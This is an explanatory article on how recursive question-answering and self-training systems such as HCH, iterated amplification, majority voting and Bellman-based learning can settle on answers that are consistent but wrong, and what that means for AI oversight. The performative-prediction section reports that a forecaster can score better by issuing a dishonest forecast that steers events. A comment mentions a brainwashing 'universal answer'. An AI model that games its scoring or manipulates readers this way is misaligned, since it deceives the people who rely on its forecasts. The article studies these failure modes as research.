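# Self-consistent but wrong fixed points of recursive question answering

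## What is a fixed point of question answering?

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, the fixed points of squaring are 0 and 1. A system that answers questions by consulting its own answers can also have a fixed point. It starts with a set of answers and repeatedly works out new ones from them, and it may reach a set that this process returns unchanged. Further rounds then give the same answers, which are consistent with each other but can still be false.

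Recursive question answering means answering a question by asking the same system subquestions and combining its answers. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a language model write small programs that split a long document and call the model again on the pieces. The model could then handle inputs more than ten times longer than it could otherwise take in. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) reduce the design to two operations. A "call" opens a fresh workspace for a subtask, and a "return" sends back the answer and discards the working. The model then has to build on that answer without seeing the reasoning behind it.

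The idealised version is a thought experiment by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he imagined a man called Hugh who owns a machine that perfectly imitates the answers Hugh would give if he could consult the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. The definition is circular because Hugh's answers and the machine's depend on each other.

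Suppose A is the system's current set of answers, one for each question it might face. The answering rule T takes A and produces the next set of answers, T(A). A is a fixed point if T(A) = A. The residual is the size of any disagreement between A and T(A). The definition of a fixed point does not depend on the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, known independently of the system.

### One question about a tree

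A tree, in the mathematician's sense, is a set of points in which one point, the root, has no parent and every other point has exactly one. Following parents upward from any point leads to the root. The question is: "what is the root of the tree containing x?" A natural answering rule is:

- if x has no parent, answer x;
- otherwise, give whatever the current answer is for x's parent.

Suppose a tree has three points, where r is the root, b is r's child, and a is b's child. The system starts with the wrong answer "b" to all three questions. The first application of the rule corrects the answer for r, because r has no parent and the rule doesn't use any other answer there. The second corrects the answer for b, which the rule copies from r, and the third corrects the answer for a. After that, every answer is "r" and applying the rule again changes nothing.

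Any other starting point leads to the same answers. In a stable set of answers, r must get "r" whatever the other answers are. Then b must get "r" too, and so must a. This tree therefore has only one fixed point, and its answers are correct.

Now suppose the rule is wrong in one case and gives "b" for a point with no parent. By the same argument, there is again exactly one stable set of answers, "b" for everything, and every starting set of answers leads to it, including the correct one. If somebody corrected all three answers to "r" by hand, the system would undo the correction in three rounds, one point at a time. Running the system longer or restarting it doesn't help, because it is already following its rule exactly. The three answers also agree with each other, as answers about points in the same tree should.

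The last case returns to the good rule but introduces an error in the data. The record lists b's parent as a, when it is really r. The data now contain a loop, since a's parent is b and b's parent is a. The rule requires only that a and b have the same answer, so any shared label is stable. Answering "r" for both is stable and correct, but answering "a" for both or "b" for both is equally stable.

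Which one the system reaches depends on accidents. If a and b start with different labels and update at the same moment, they swap labels forever and never settle. If they update in turn, the first copies the second and they agree from then on, on whatever the second happened to hold. (If the loop were real and not a slip in the record, there would be no root to find, and every label would be wrong.)

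In a literal recursion, a call about a would trigger a call about b, which would trigger another call about a, and no answer would ever come back. Yang and colleagues treat the output of such a computation as undefined. This failure is visible because the program hangs. Fixed points become a problem when a stored answer or a trained model replaces the subcall. A trained model gives some answer to nearly any question, so the loop produces a label and looks finished.

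In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it raised the same problem about Hugh and suggested that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. One might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into giving the same universal answer. Christiano agreed that unless the chains of queries end somewhere, Hugh's behaviour does not determine the machine's answers. He added that anyone worried about a bad solution has to rule it out, and should not count on a method "magically finding the answer". Mathematicians can prove that a fixed point is unique under certain conditions, but the loop shows that uniqueness isn't guaranteed.

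### Three ways to be stably wrong

The loop and the misnamed root illustrate two kinds of stable error. The answering rule can have several solutions, and the system can settle on a false one, as in the loop. The rule can also be mistaken, so that its only solution is false, as with the misnamed root. The remaining possibility is that the rule is good and has a single, true solution, but training stops when the answers nearly satisfy the rule and are still far from the truth.

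A system can be near a fixed point and still be wrong everywhere, because "near" measures only how well its answers fit its own rule. Suppose a system gives the same wrong label to all 100 points in a chain, where each point is the parent of the next. Ninety-nine points pass the rule because they agree with their parents, and only the root fails. The residual is 1% even though every answer is wrong, so someone who looked only at the residual would think the system was almost correct.

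The best-studied instance comes from reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as giving a model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. Many reinforcement learning programs recursively predict how much reward will follow from a given situation. Their predictions should satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the answer for the present situation equals the reward for the next step plus a fraction (often 0.99) of the answer for wherever that step leads. Given a complete description of the task, the equation has exactly one solution, the true one.

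Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, found that a small residual in this equation usually doesn't mean accurate predictions. Suppose the fraction is 0.99 and every prediction is too high by 1. The left side of the equation is then too high by 1 and the right side by 0.99, so the residual is only 0.01, because errors in the same direction largely cancel. With the same fraction, an average residual of 1 is compatible with an average error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. On standard benchmarks, programs that directly minimised the residual got smaller residuals but made larger errors than programs that applied the rule repeatedly.

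Gaps in the data turn a rule with one solution into a rule with infinitely many. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two situations and no reward, so both true predictions are 0. If the data record only the step from the first situation to the second, predictions of 99 for the first and 100 for the second satisfy the equation exactly, since 99 is 0.99 times 100. So does any other pair in that proportion. Like the loop in the tree, the missing step removes the one fact that would have made the answers depend on the world.

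The main reason to distinguish these cases is that they need different fixes. More computation fixes the chain of 100 points, because applying the rule 100 times carries the correct label down from the root. It doesn't help when the root is misnamed, because somebody has to repair the rule. In the loop, the system needs a fact from outside, such as the true parent of b.

### How language models come to learn from their own answers

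Unlike the tree system, which holds one answer per question, a language model can give different answers to the same question. It produces text a piece at a time, computing a probability for every candidate piece, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is the usual reason the answers vary. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, answers can vary even when the software always picks the most likely piece, because the number of other users on the server changes how the arithmetic rounds. For a language model, then, A is best read as the probabilities of the possible answers.

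Majority voting uses this scatter by sampling many answers to one question and keeping the most frequent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They called it "self-consistency", meaning agreement across repeated samples. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same final answer more than faulty ones do. With 40 samples per question, majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

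The gain from voting depends on the right answer being the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote over 101 samples is then right only about 2% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" for cases like this, where extra samples only reinforce the wrong vote. At the extreme, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out, a model can produce the same wrong answer on every sample, so voting cannot change the result.

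Distillation changes the model itself, which voting alone does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation as training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", so that the student imitates the teacher directly. The teacher can be the same model given more time to generate and answer subquestions or to vote over its samples. Training the model to give those slower answers immediately moves it from A towards T(A), and repeating the cycle applies T again. The cycle reaches a fixed point when the model's immediate answers already match what the slower process would produce.

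In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a training scheme with this structure and tried it on toy problems, including a version of the tree question. In the amplification step, a person breaks a question into subquestions, several copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to predict the combined answer, and the next round starts from the improved model.

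Reinforcement learning can also train a model toward its own answers. Where nobody has the correct answer, a developer can reward the model for matching the majority-vote label, the most frequent answer among its own samples. When that label is wrong, training reinforces a wrong answer, and *SIMIT* (2026) proves for one such reward that this lowers the probability of the correct answer.

### Why the problem arises in AI oversight

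This matters because developers have no answer key for many tasks, often including the ones they most want help with. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work "beyond human scale", which no single person can do or understand well enough to judge a machine's work on it. Waiting to see how the economy turns out is possible but very slow. Their scheme has no external measure of a good answer. The standard depends entirely on how the person splits up questions and combines the replies, so a flaw in that procedure is a flaw in T.

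The same shortage affects checking. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) notes that good human supervision, for both training and evaluation, gets harder to obtain as AI systems approach and pass expert level. Even the best experts know only a narrow field. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) relays a related warning that when AI systems do research on tasks that are hard to supervise, flawed human judgement can let their errors go undetected. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Researchers have proposed many protocols for this, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

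Consistency is attractive because it can be checked without an answer key. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training examples, and searched for the set of labels in which the model could best predict each label from all the others. They recognized that giving every example the same label is a degenerate solution, because each label is then easy to predict from the rest, whichever label is used.

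The remedy was to add simple logical rules, for instance that two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be true. Read literally, this rule prevents marking everything true but still allows marking everything false, so the method also relies on what the model already knows about mathematics.

People's answers can also be consistent but wrong. In one test, Wen and colleagues showed five annotators pairs of blog posts and asked which post in each pair a man had written. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, but they were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

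## When do the rules for answering allow only one stable set of answers?

Paul Christiano first published his thought experiment about Hugh and the machine in January 2016. He called it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as a precise way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". It can do that only if the definition picks out a single set of answers, which it may not. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it also worried that a real system might settle on the wrong solution, since nobody can simulate an endless supply of Hughs and any real system will only approximate HCH.

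In the worst case, Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its reply. Vaniver, another commenter, pointed out that this creates an infinite chain of delegation in which no work gets done. The answering rule T then gives T(A) = A for every set of answers A, so every set is a fixed point, including the false ones.

Hugh therefore has to contribute something of his own. Two standard mathematical conditions each guarantee exactly one fixed point. Either every chain of subquestions ends, or the rule shrinks the differences between sets of answers.

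### Chains of subquestions that end

Richard Kennaway suggested in a comment on paulfchristiano's post that Hugh should ask the machine only questions "smaller" than the one he is answering. Size can be any measure that cannot decrease forever, such as the number of pages left to read. Computer scientists call this kind of recursion well-founded.

The proof that it has one fixed point goes by induction on depth. The depth of a question is the length of the longest chain of subquestions below it. (This assumes that each question leads to a limited number of subquestions.)

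- At depth 0, Hugh asks nothing. His answer is the same whatever the machine's current answers are, so all fixed points agree on it.
- Now suppose all fixed points agree on every question of depth less than n. For a question of depth n, Hugh consults only those questions. He gets the same replies in every fixed point, so he gives the same answer.

Agreement at depth 0 therefore gives agreement at depth 1, then at depth 2, and so on. Working upwards this way also constructs a fixed point, so exactly one exists. If Hugh's answers are random, the same argument applies to their probabilities.

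If two fixed points disagree about a question, they must also disagree about at least one of its subquestions, then about one of that subquestion's subquestions, and so on without end. If the number of questions is finite, this chain must eventually return to a question it has already passed through. So anyone who finds two different fixed points can trace their disagreement to a loop.

A limited budget forces every chain of subquestions to end. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research organisation Ought of ways to split tasks among many workers, the person at the top has a fixed budget of calls to other people. Anyone who asks a subquestion passes on part of their remaining budget. HCH is the limiting case with no cap on the number of calls.

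If each call uses at least one unit of the budget, a budget of n allows no chain longer than n calls. A time budget also works if each call uses some minimum amount. Halving the time at each call isn't enough by itself, because the remaining time never reaches zero. The same question with a budget of five and with a budget of four counts as two different questions, so a chain that comes back to a question does so with a smaller budget and doesn't form a loop.

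In the tree with the faulty record, a question about *a* with a budget of five leads to one about *b* with a budget of four, and so on until somebody has to answer with no budget left. Whether that person guesses "*a*" or says "I don't know", their response becomes the answer at every level. The budget makes the answer unique but doesn't supply the missing fact about *b*'s parent.

cousin_it asked how much a finite tree of people could achieve if it had ten levels and each person thought for a day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree could do up to 1.1 billion days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that, with one addition to the model, it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he said that most people were less optimistic. Kennaway doubted that the tree gained anything except speed, since the unaided Hugh could have done the same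 work himself.

A trained model lacks this guarantee if it sees the question but not the remaining budget, because it then has to give the same answer at every level, and its answers can again depend on themselves. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Rafael Harth described a version that keeps the levels separate, starting with a prediction of what the unaided human would say and adding one level at a time. Each level needs its own training run, so nobody could build a version with infinitely many levels.

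### Rules that shrink differences

Even when answers depend on each other in a loop, the rules allow only one stable set if each answer depends only weakly on the others. Banach's fixed-point theorem makes this precise. For example, if a map of a city lies on a floor in that city, exactly one point on the map is directly above the place it represents, because the map shrinks all distances.

The distance between two sets of answers is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same answer. T has at most one fixed point if, for some number c below 1, applying T to any two sets of answers leaves them at most c times as far apart as before. If A and B are both fixed points, T leaves them unchanged, so the distance between them is at most c times itself. That distance must therefore be zero, which means A and B are the same.

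A fixed point always exists, because each application of T changes the answers by at most c times as much as the previous application did. These changes add up to a finite total, so the answers converge, and T leaves the limit unchanged. The same reasoning shows that a set of answers is never further from the fixed point than its residual divided by 1 − c. When c is 0.99, this bound is 100 times the residual, which explains the upper figure given earlier for the Bellman equation.

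For example, suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question by sampling its own current answer three times and returning the majority. If the current probability of "yes" is p, the next one is 3p² − 2p³. The fixed points are 0%, 50% and 100%. Adding a little outside noise doesn't necessarily remove the extra fixed points. If the system ignores the votes and tosses a coin 10% of the time, there are still three, at about 6%, 50% and 94%. With this noise, the rule multiplies the difference between two probabilities near 50% by up to 1.35.

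If the coin decides more than a third of the time, the factor falls below 1 everywhere and only one fixed point remains. That fixed point is 50%, so the system is equivalent to a coin toss. The condition in Banach's theorem limits how much a system can learn from its own earlier answers, which may have been useful.

### Leaving circular questions unanswered

Another approach is to allow loops but leave the questions in them unanswered. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, did this for sentences about truth. He began with no sentence counted as true or false. In the first round, sentences that don't mention truth get their values from the facts, so "snow is white" is counted as true. In the next round, "'snow is white' is true" is counted as true too, and so on.

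Each round can add values but never changes existing ones. The additions must eventually stop because the sentences would run out, though this may take infinitely many rounds. The result is a fixed point, now called the least fixed point because every fixed point contains all of its values. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it gets a value in this process. Grounded sentences therefore have the same value in every fixed point.

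"This sentence is true" is ungrounded. Its value depends only on itself, so the process never reaches it. But if somebody starts by giving it a value, true or false, it keeps that value, like the points in the looped tree, where any shared label was stable. The liar sentence, "this sentence is false", has no value in any fixed point, because if it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true.

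A question-answering system can have more than one stable answer to a question, or none. Suppose its rule is to look up its current answer and reply truthfully about it. If the question is "will you answer yes to this question?", "yes" and "no" are both stable, and either is correct. The question "will you answer no to this question?" has no stable answer, because if the current answer is "no", the next is "yes", and the one after that is "no" again.

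The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) describes the same cycle for the liar sentence, whose truth value flips each time one reconsiders it. The revision theory models this flipping and doesn't try to block it.

If a system answers "will you answer no?" with probabilities, and says "yes" exactly as often as it currently says "no", its only fixed point is 50%. However, a system that starts at 90% "yes" goes to 10%, then back to 90%, and never reaches 50%. Averaging the old and new probabilities would take it there in one step. Even at 50%, every answer it gives is false, because when it says "yes" it hasn't answered "no", and when it says "no" it has.

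Kripke showed that such questions can't be screened out in advance by their wording. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Both are ordinary statements that one could usually settle by checking the record. But if Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, and this is Jones's only assertion about it, each statement is true if and only if it is false. Similarly, "what is the root of the tree containing a?" is a good question unless the record contains a loop.

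A system can detect some loops as it runs. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass along the whole list of questions that led to the current one, so that a repeated question would show up, and could reply that he didn't know how to make progress. This comes close to Kripke's method, as long as "I don't know" means only that there is no answer yet. If Hugh concludes that a theorem is false because the machine has found no proof, a later proof would overturn his answer. Kripke's construction depends on answers never changing in this way.

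The method can also be too cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three sentences that refer to each other in a circle:

1. Sentence 2 is true or sentence 3 is true.
2. Sentence 1 is true.
3. Sentence 1 is not true.

Sentence 1 is either true or not, so either sentence 2 or sentence 3 is true, which makes sentence 1 true. Sentence 2 is therefore true and sentence 3 false. Applying the rule repeatedly produces these values within three rounds from any starting point, and no other assignment of true and false is stable. So chains that end are enough for a unique set of answers, but they aren't necessary. Most theories that, like Kripke's, leave some sentences without a value still give no value to any of these three.

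### Answers that make themselves true

The correct root of a tree stays the same whatever a system says about it. A public forecast can change the thing it is about. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, a published forecast of p makes the probability of a run equal to

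p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points. If the newspaper publishes any of them, the probability of a run is exactly what it published. A forecast of 50% leads to a probability of 47.6%, and a forecast of 70% leads to 71.8%. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match the resulting probability, the forecast converges to 10% from anywhere below 60% and to 90% from anywhere above.

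These answers are self-fulfilling, which is different from being stable and false. Checking against the true record exposes a stable false answer, such as the claim that b is the root. A newspaper that always said 90% would pass the same check, because about nine in ten such banks would suffer a run. The problem is that most of those runs wouldn't have happened if the newspaper had said 10%.

Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless treat fixed points as the standard for an honest forecast. Readers can't rely on a forecast of 20% if publishing it makes the true probability 32%. By Banach's theorem, there is only one honest forecast if the forecast's influence is weak enough that any change in it changes the true probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change.

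A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that honesty earns the best expected score, provided the forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts do affect events, a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score from a dishonest forecast, even if there is only one honest forecast.

For example, suppose publishing p makes the probability of a run 24% plus 0.4 times p, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The only honest forecast is 40%, and its expected penalty is 0.240. Saying 20% lowers the true probability to 32% and the expected penalty to 0.232. The 20% forecast is less accurate, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which reduces the expected penalty by more than the inaccuracy adds.

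With two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, although the rewards become very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can do this in general when there are three or more outcomes.

Their alternative is to choose the forecast while holding the probabilities of the outcomes fixed, then update those probabilities and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this leads to an honest forecast. If several honest forecasts are possible, the starting point determines which one the process reaches, so the forecaster has no incentive to steer the world towards the one it prefers. However, the newspaper can still end up at 90%.

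Ordinary use can have the same effect without anybody designing it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who repeatedly put the same question to a predictor. Each time, the predictor takes into account its previous answer and people's likely reaction to it, until its answer stops changing. The proposed remedy is to ask what would happen if everyone ignored the prediction. The correct answer then no longer depends on the prediction, so the prediction cannot fulfil itself. The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody acts on it, and people usually ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

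### A unique answer can still be wrong

The induction on depth depends only on which answers the rule uses, and Banach's argument depends only on how strongly those answers affect the result. Neither uses the ground truth, so both proofs also work for a mistaken rule, like the one that gave the wrong name to the root of the tree.

Ought illustrates recursion with a person who has to multiply 351 by 5,019. The person asks other people for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then adds the remaining 5,019 to get 1,761,669. If the person always forgets to add the remaining 5,019, every subanswer is still correct and every chain of questions still ends, but the only stable answer is 1,756,650, which is wrong. Ought notes that a mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and that a mistake further down can spread if the people who use it aren't careful.

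Answering "no" to every question satisfies the conditions of both theorems as well as any rule can. This rule asks no subquestions and reduces the difference between any two sets of answers to zero, so it reaches its only fixed point in one round from any starting point.

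## How can training on a system's own subanswers preserve errors?

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model on answers that a person works out with the model's help. They write H for the person, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the team of H and several copies of X. X starts out answering at random. If A is X's current set of answers, then T(A) is the team's set of answers. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge tree of people like Hugh's.

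An expert's time is expensive, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. Four processes run at once:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records H's subquestions and final answers.
2. H′ trains on those records.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the answers from the third process.

At first X's replies are useless, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those next.

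One test task shows this order. A permutation σ shuffles the numbers from 1 to 64, and the question is where a number ends up after many shuffles. H can look up a single shuffle. To find where 5 goes after eight, H asks X where 5 goes after four, gets 12, for example, and then asks where 12 goes after four. X can't answer these questions until it has learned four shuffles. That depends on learning two shuffles first, which H can work out from two look-ups.

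The finished X answers in one step and may use a completely different method from H's, so nobody can inspect its subanswers to find the faulty one.

### Where the truth comes in

Facts enter this loop only through the questions that H can answer without X. Everything else in T(A) comes from X's replies and how H combines them.

Suppose X is wrong about where 5 goes after two shuffles. H works that out from two look-ups, so X's training target is correct even though X's own answer is wrong. The correction then spreads to four shuffles, eight, and so on. But if a look-up returns the wrong answer, or H combines the replies badly, the training target is wrong. X then learns the error, and H uses it to work out later answers.

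H′ can add errors of its own, because X trains on H′'s work rather than H's. Christiano and colleagues warn that the training questions also have to cover all the subquestions. If X never trains on a subquestion, nothing moves X's answer towards the truth.

The shortest-path task contains a loop. X has to name the first step on the shortest route from x to y in a network, and H asks X the same question as one of its subquestions. H compares X's suggestion with an alternative, sometimes a random neighbour of x, and keeps the one closer to y. H also checks that each suggestion is a neighbour of x. The distance from x to y is 1 if the two are directly linked, and otherwise one more than the distance from the chosen neighbour to y.

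This loop is harmless. Stable distances can't be too short, because they fall by one at each step and can't fall below 1, so following them always traces a real route to y of the stated length. Distances that are too long eventually get corrected, starting near y and moving outwards, as H tries the better neighbour at each point and switches to it.

### What the experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues tried five toy tasks:

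- following a repeated permutation;
- evaluating a variable defined in terms of other variables;
- adding up the entries of a table that match a pattern;
- finding distances in a network;
- finding the label of a tree from one of its points.

A hand-written program played the role of H. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 of the program's decompositions, depending on the task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown", although it used about twice as much computation per question.

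This is evidence that the loop can reach true answers when T is right, but we learn much less from it about what happens when T is slightly wrong. The system moved on to larger problems whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from the team, so the test measured the residual rather than accuracy, and an X that had learned a faulty procedure would also have passed.

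Christiano and colleagues say that a hand-written H does not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to copy them. Their example of a messy question is which of two public transit designs is better. H might ask about cost, usefulness and risks, but weighing them takes value judgements that nobody can look up. If H never thinks to ask about flooding, every subanswer could be correct and X would still learn to approve stations that flood.

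Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a related method on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They cut each book into pieces and trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise the pieces, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Over 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

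In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". The people scoring each summary compared it with its immediate input, not with the book, so a next-level summary that repeated the marriage proposal would have counted as accurate.

Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any single stage, because they contained errors from every level. Training on the full tree of tasks didn't help, and the last large model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues did not distil the process into a model that summarises a book in one step, so the errors built up even without distillation.

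At least one large laboratory still includes the idea in its plans. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "amplified oversight", which systematically reduces questions too hard to supervise to ones that the company hypothesizes can be supervised.

### How small errors add up

The table task shows how quickly errors accumulate. To add up 64 entries, H asks X for the sum of each half and adds the two replies. Each half is split and summed the same way, down to single entries. The full calculation takes 64 look-ups and 63 additions, or 127 steps. If each step independently goes wrong 1% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.99 to the power of 127, or about 28%. For a table of 256 entries, it is about 0.6%.

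Voting works well against errors like these. If three copies do each step and the majority answer is kept, a step fails only when at least two copies get it wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance that all 127 steps are correct rises from 28% to 96%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. A small language model chose each move separately, and the system kept sampling until one move was three votes ahead of every other. The system made no errors. By their formula, a model that is wrong 1% of the time would need a lead of only four votes for a 99% chance of a perfect run.

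The method works only if the correct move is more likely than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model a correct strategy in the prompt. When they ran a trial of 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times, which suggested that errors were close to independent. In the full run, however, a few moves were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong and badly formatted replies reduced these correlated errors.

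Now suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to 1% of the steps. Its accuracy is still 99%, but all three votes on such a step are the same wrong answer, so the chance of getting all 127 steps right stays at about 28%. Distillation can turn an occasional mistake into a consistent one. A team's single mistake becomes a training label, and if X learns it, every copy of X repeats it.

### Reliability amplification

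Ought points out that more calls create more chances to fail, so a system has to become more reliable as it becomes more capable. Christiano's proposal, "reliability amplification", adds a discussion before the vote. Three copies of the system talk, each proposes an answer, and each says which proposals it approves of. The system then picks at random among the most approved proposals.

Discussion between the copies matters because a hard question can have many good answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking at random. The copies will rarely agree, so a vote alone cannot reveal the bad answer, and the system fails 1% of the time unless the copies can agree on something good. The copies also need similar abilities, because a much more capable bad copy could persuade the others.

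Splitting up a question multiplies the error rate, while voting, in the best case, roughly squares it. If each copy fails 0.1% of the time, a question that needs ten calls fails about 1% of the time, and a three-way vote on the result lowers this to 0.03%. This is below the starting rate, so the cycle can continue. But if each copy fails 10% of the time, ten calls raise the failure rate to 65%, and the vote raises it further to 72%.

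The scheme therefore requires that failures be rare on every question, not just on average. Christiano treats questions that a system nearly always gets wrong as a separate problem, which he calls "security amplification".

### Errors that training keeps

Arithmetic is useful for studying this kind of self-training because researchers can check every answer even if they withhold the correct ones from the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) had a model add numbers step by step, then trained the next version to give the same answers without the steps. They supplied correct examples only for numbers of up to six digits, but repeating the cycle taught the model to add numbers of up to 29 digits.

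In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had small models answer problems slightly harder than those they had trained on, then trained the models on their own answers. When numbers were written with the units digit first, a model that started with correct sums of up to 16 digits reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits.

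The same procedure collapsed within ten rounds when numbers were written the usual way. Errors in one round's answers produced more errors in the next, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". Many wrong answers were too short because the model had dropped digits. Discarding short answers kept accuracy above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits.

For multiplication, researchers trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On problems with a five-digit and a six-digit number, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed this filter were correct. Separately trained models make more varied mistakes than copies of one model, so their agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct. The other 6.7% of the kept answers were wrong but were still used in training as correct answers.

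Lee and colleagues also tested later versions of a model on 19-digit sums that it had answered wrongly and then trained on. Accuracy on those sums fell with further rounds. Each round added new answers but left the old ones unchanged, so the model kept training on its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues' system used each answer about ten times and then discarded it, so an improved X could replace an earlier wrong answer, provided that H's procedure was right.

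The memorised errors didn't always spread. Models often learned to add longer numbers correctly while treating the wrong sums as exceptions. When Lee and colleagues planted errors, random wrong answers did less damage than realistic ones, such as dropped digits. One likely reason is that a model can only memorise a random error, but it can learn to drop digits and then do so in new sums.

Many later recursive systems bring in correct answers from outside:

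- Yang and colleagues trained a model to play out small games of Go using examples from an exact solver.
- *LADDER* (2025) has a model generate easier and easier versions of a problem and learn from solving them, with a numerical check on its solutions.
- *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) trains recursive calls on 2,479 recorded dialogues. In 2,277 of them the answer passed an automatic check, and in the others the model stopped correctly after failing twice.

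*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), in which a model writes its own problems, concedes that models "can reinforce their own errors" without any external grounding.

Deeper recursion can introduce errors that are not independent, even with no further training. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiments with recursive calls on long documents and found that a second level of calls often lowered accuracy. In one case, the calls didn't search the document and instead returned nuclear physics numbers from the model's training.

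### What the Bellman equation adds

Christiano and colleagues compare their method to the way reinforcement learning programs use the Bellman equation. The equation shows how the error in one answer depends on the errors in the answers it is based on.

Let s be a situation, s′ the next one and γ the fraction that multiplies the next value. Write V(s) for the predicted value and e(s) for its error. The residual is the gap between the two sides of the equation:

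residual(s) = V(s) − [reward + γV(s′)]

For the true values this gap is zero. Subtracting the true equation from the predicted one leaves only the errors:

residual(s) = e(s) − γe(s′), so e(s) = residual(s) + γe(s′)

The same formula applies to e(s′), then to the error after that, and so on. This gives:

e(s) = residual(s) + γ residual(s′) + γ² residual(s″) + …

If no residual is larger than R, the error is at most R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R/(1 − γ), the same bound that Banach's argument gave. A constant error reaches this bound. With γ = 0.99, for example, a constant error of 10 leaves a residual of only 0.1.

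In the table task, no fraction like γ shrinks the errors. The error in a sum is its own residual plus the full errors of both halves, so a residual of R at all 127 steps can produce an error of 127R in the top sum.

All of this assumes complete data. In the earlier example of two situations with no reward, predictions of 99 and 100 fitted the only recorded step exactly, although both true values were 0. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the data omit even one relevant situation that can follow from those included.

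The training method matters too. One method reduces the residual directly and can change the predictions on both sides of the equation, so it can alter the later value to fit the earlier one, like someone who changes a subanswer to fit the conclusion. Another method holds the later value fixed for a while and changes only the earlier one.

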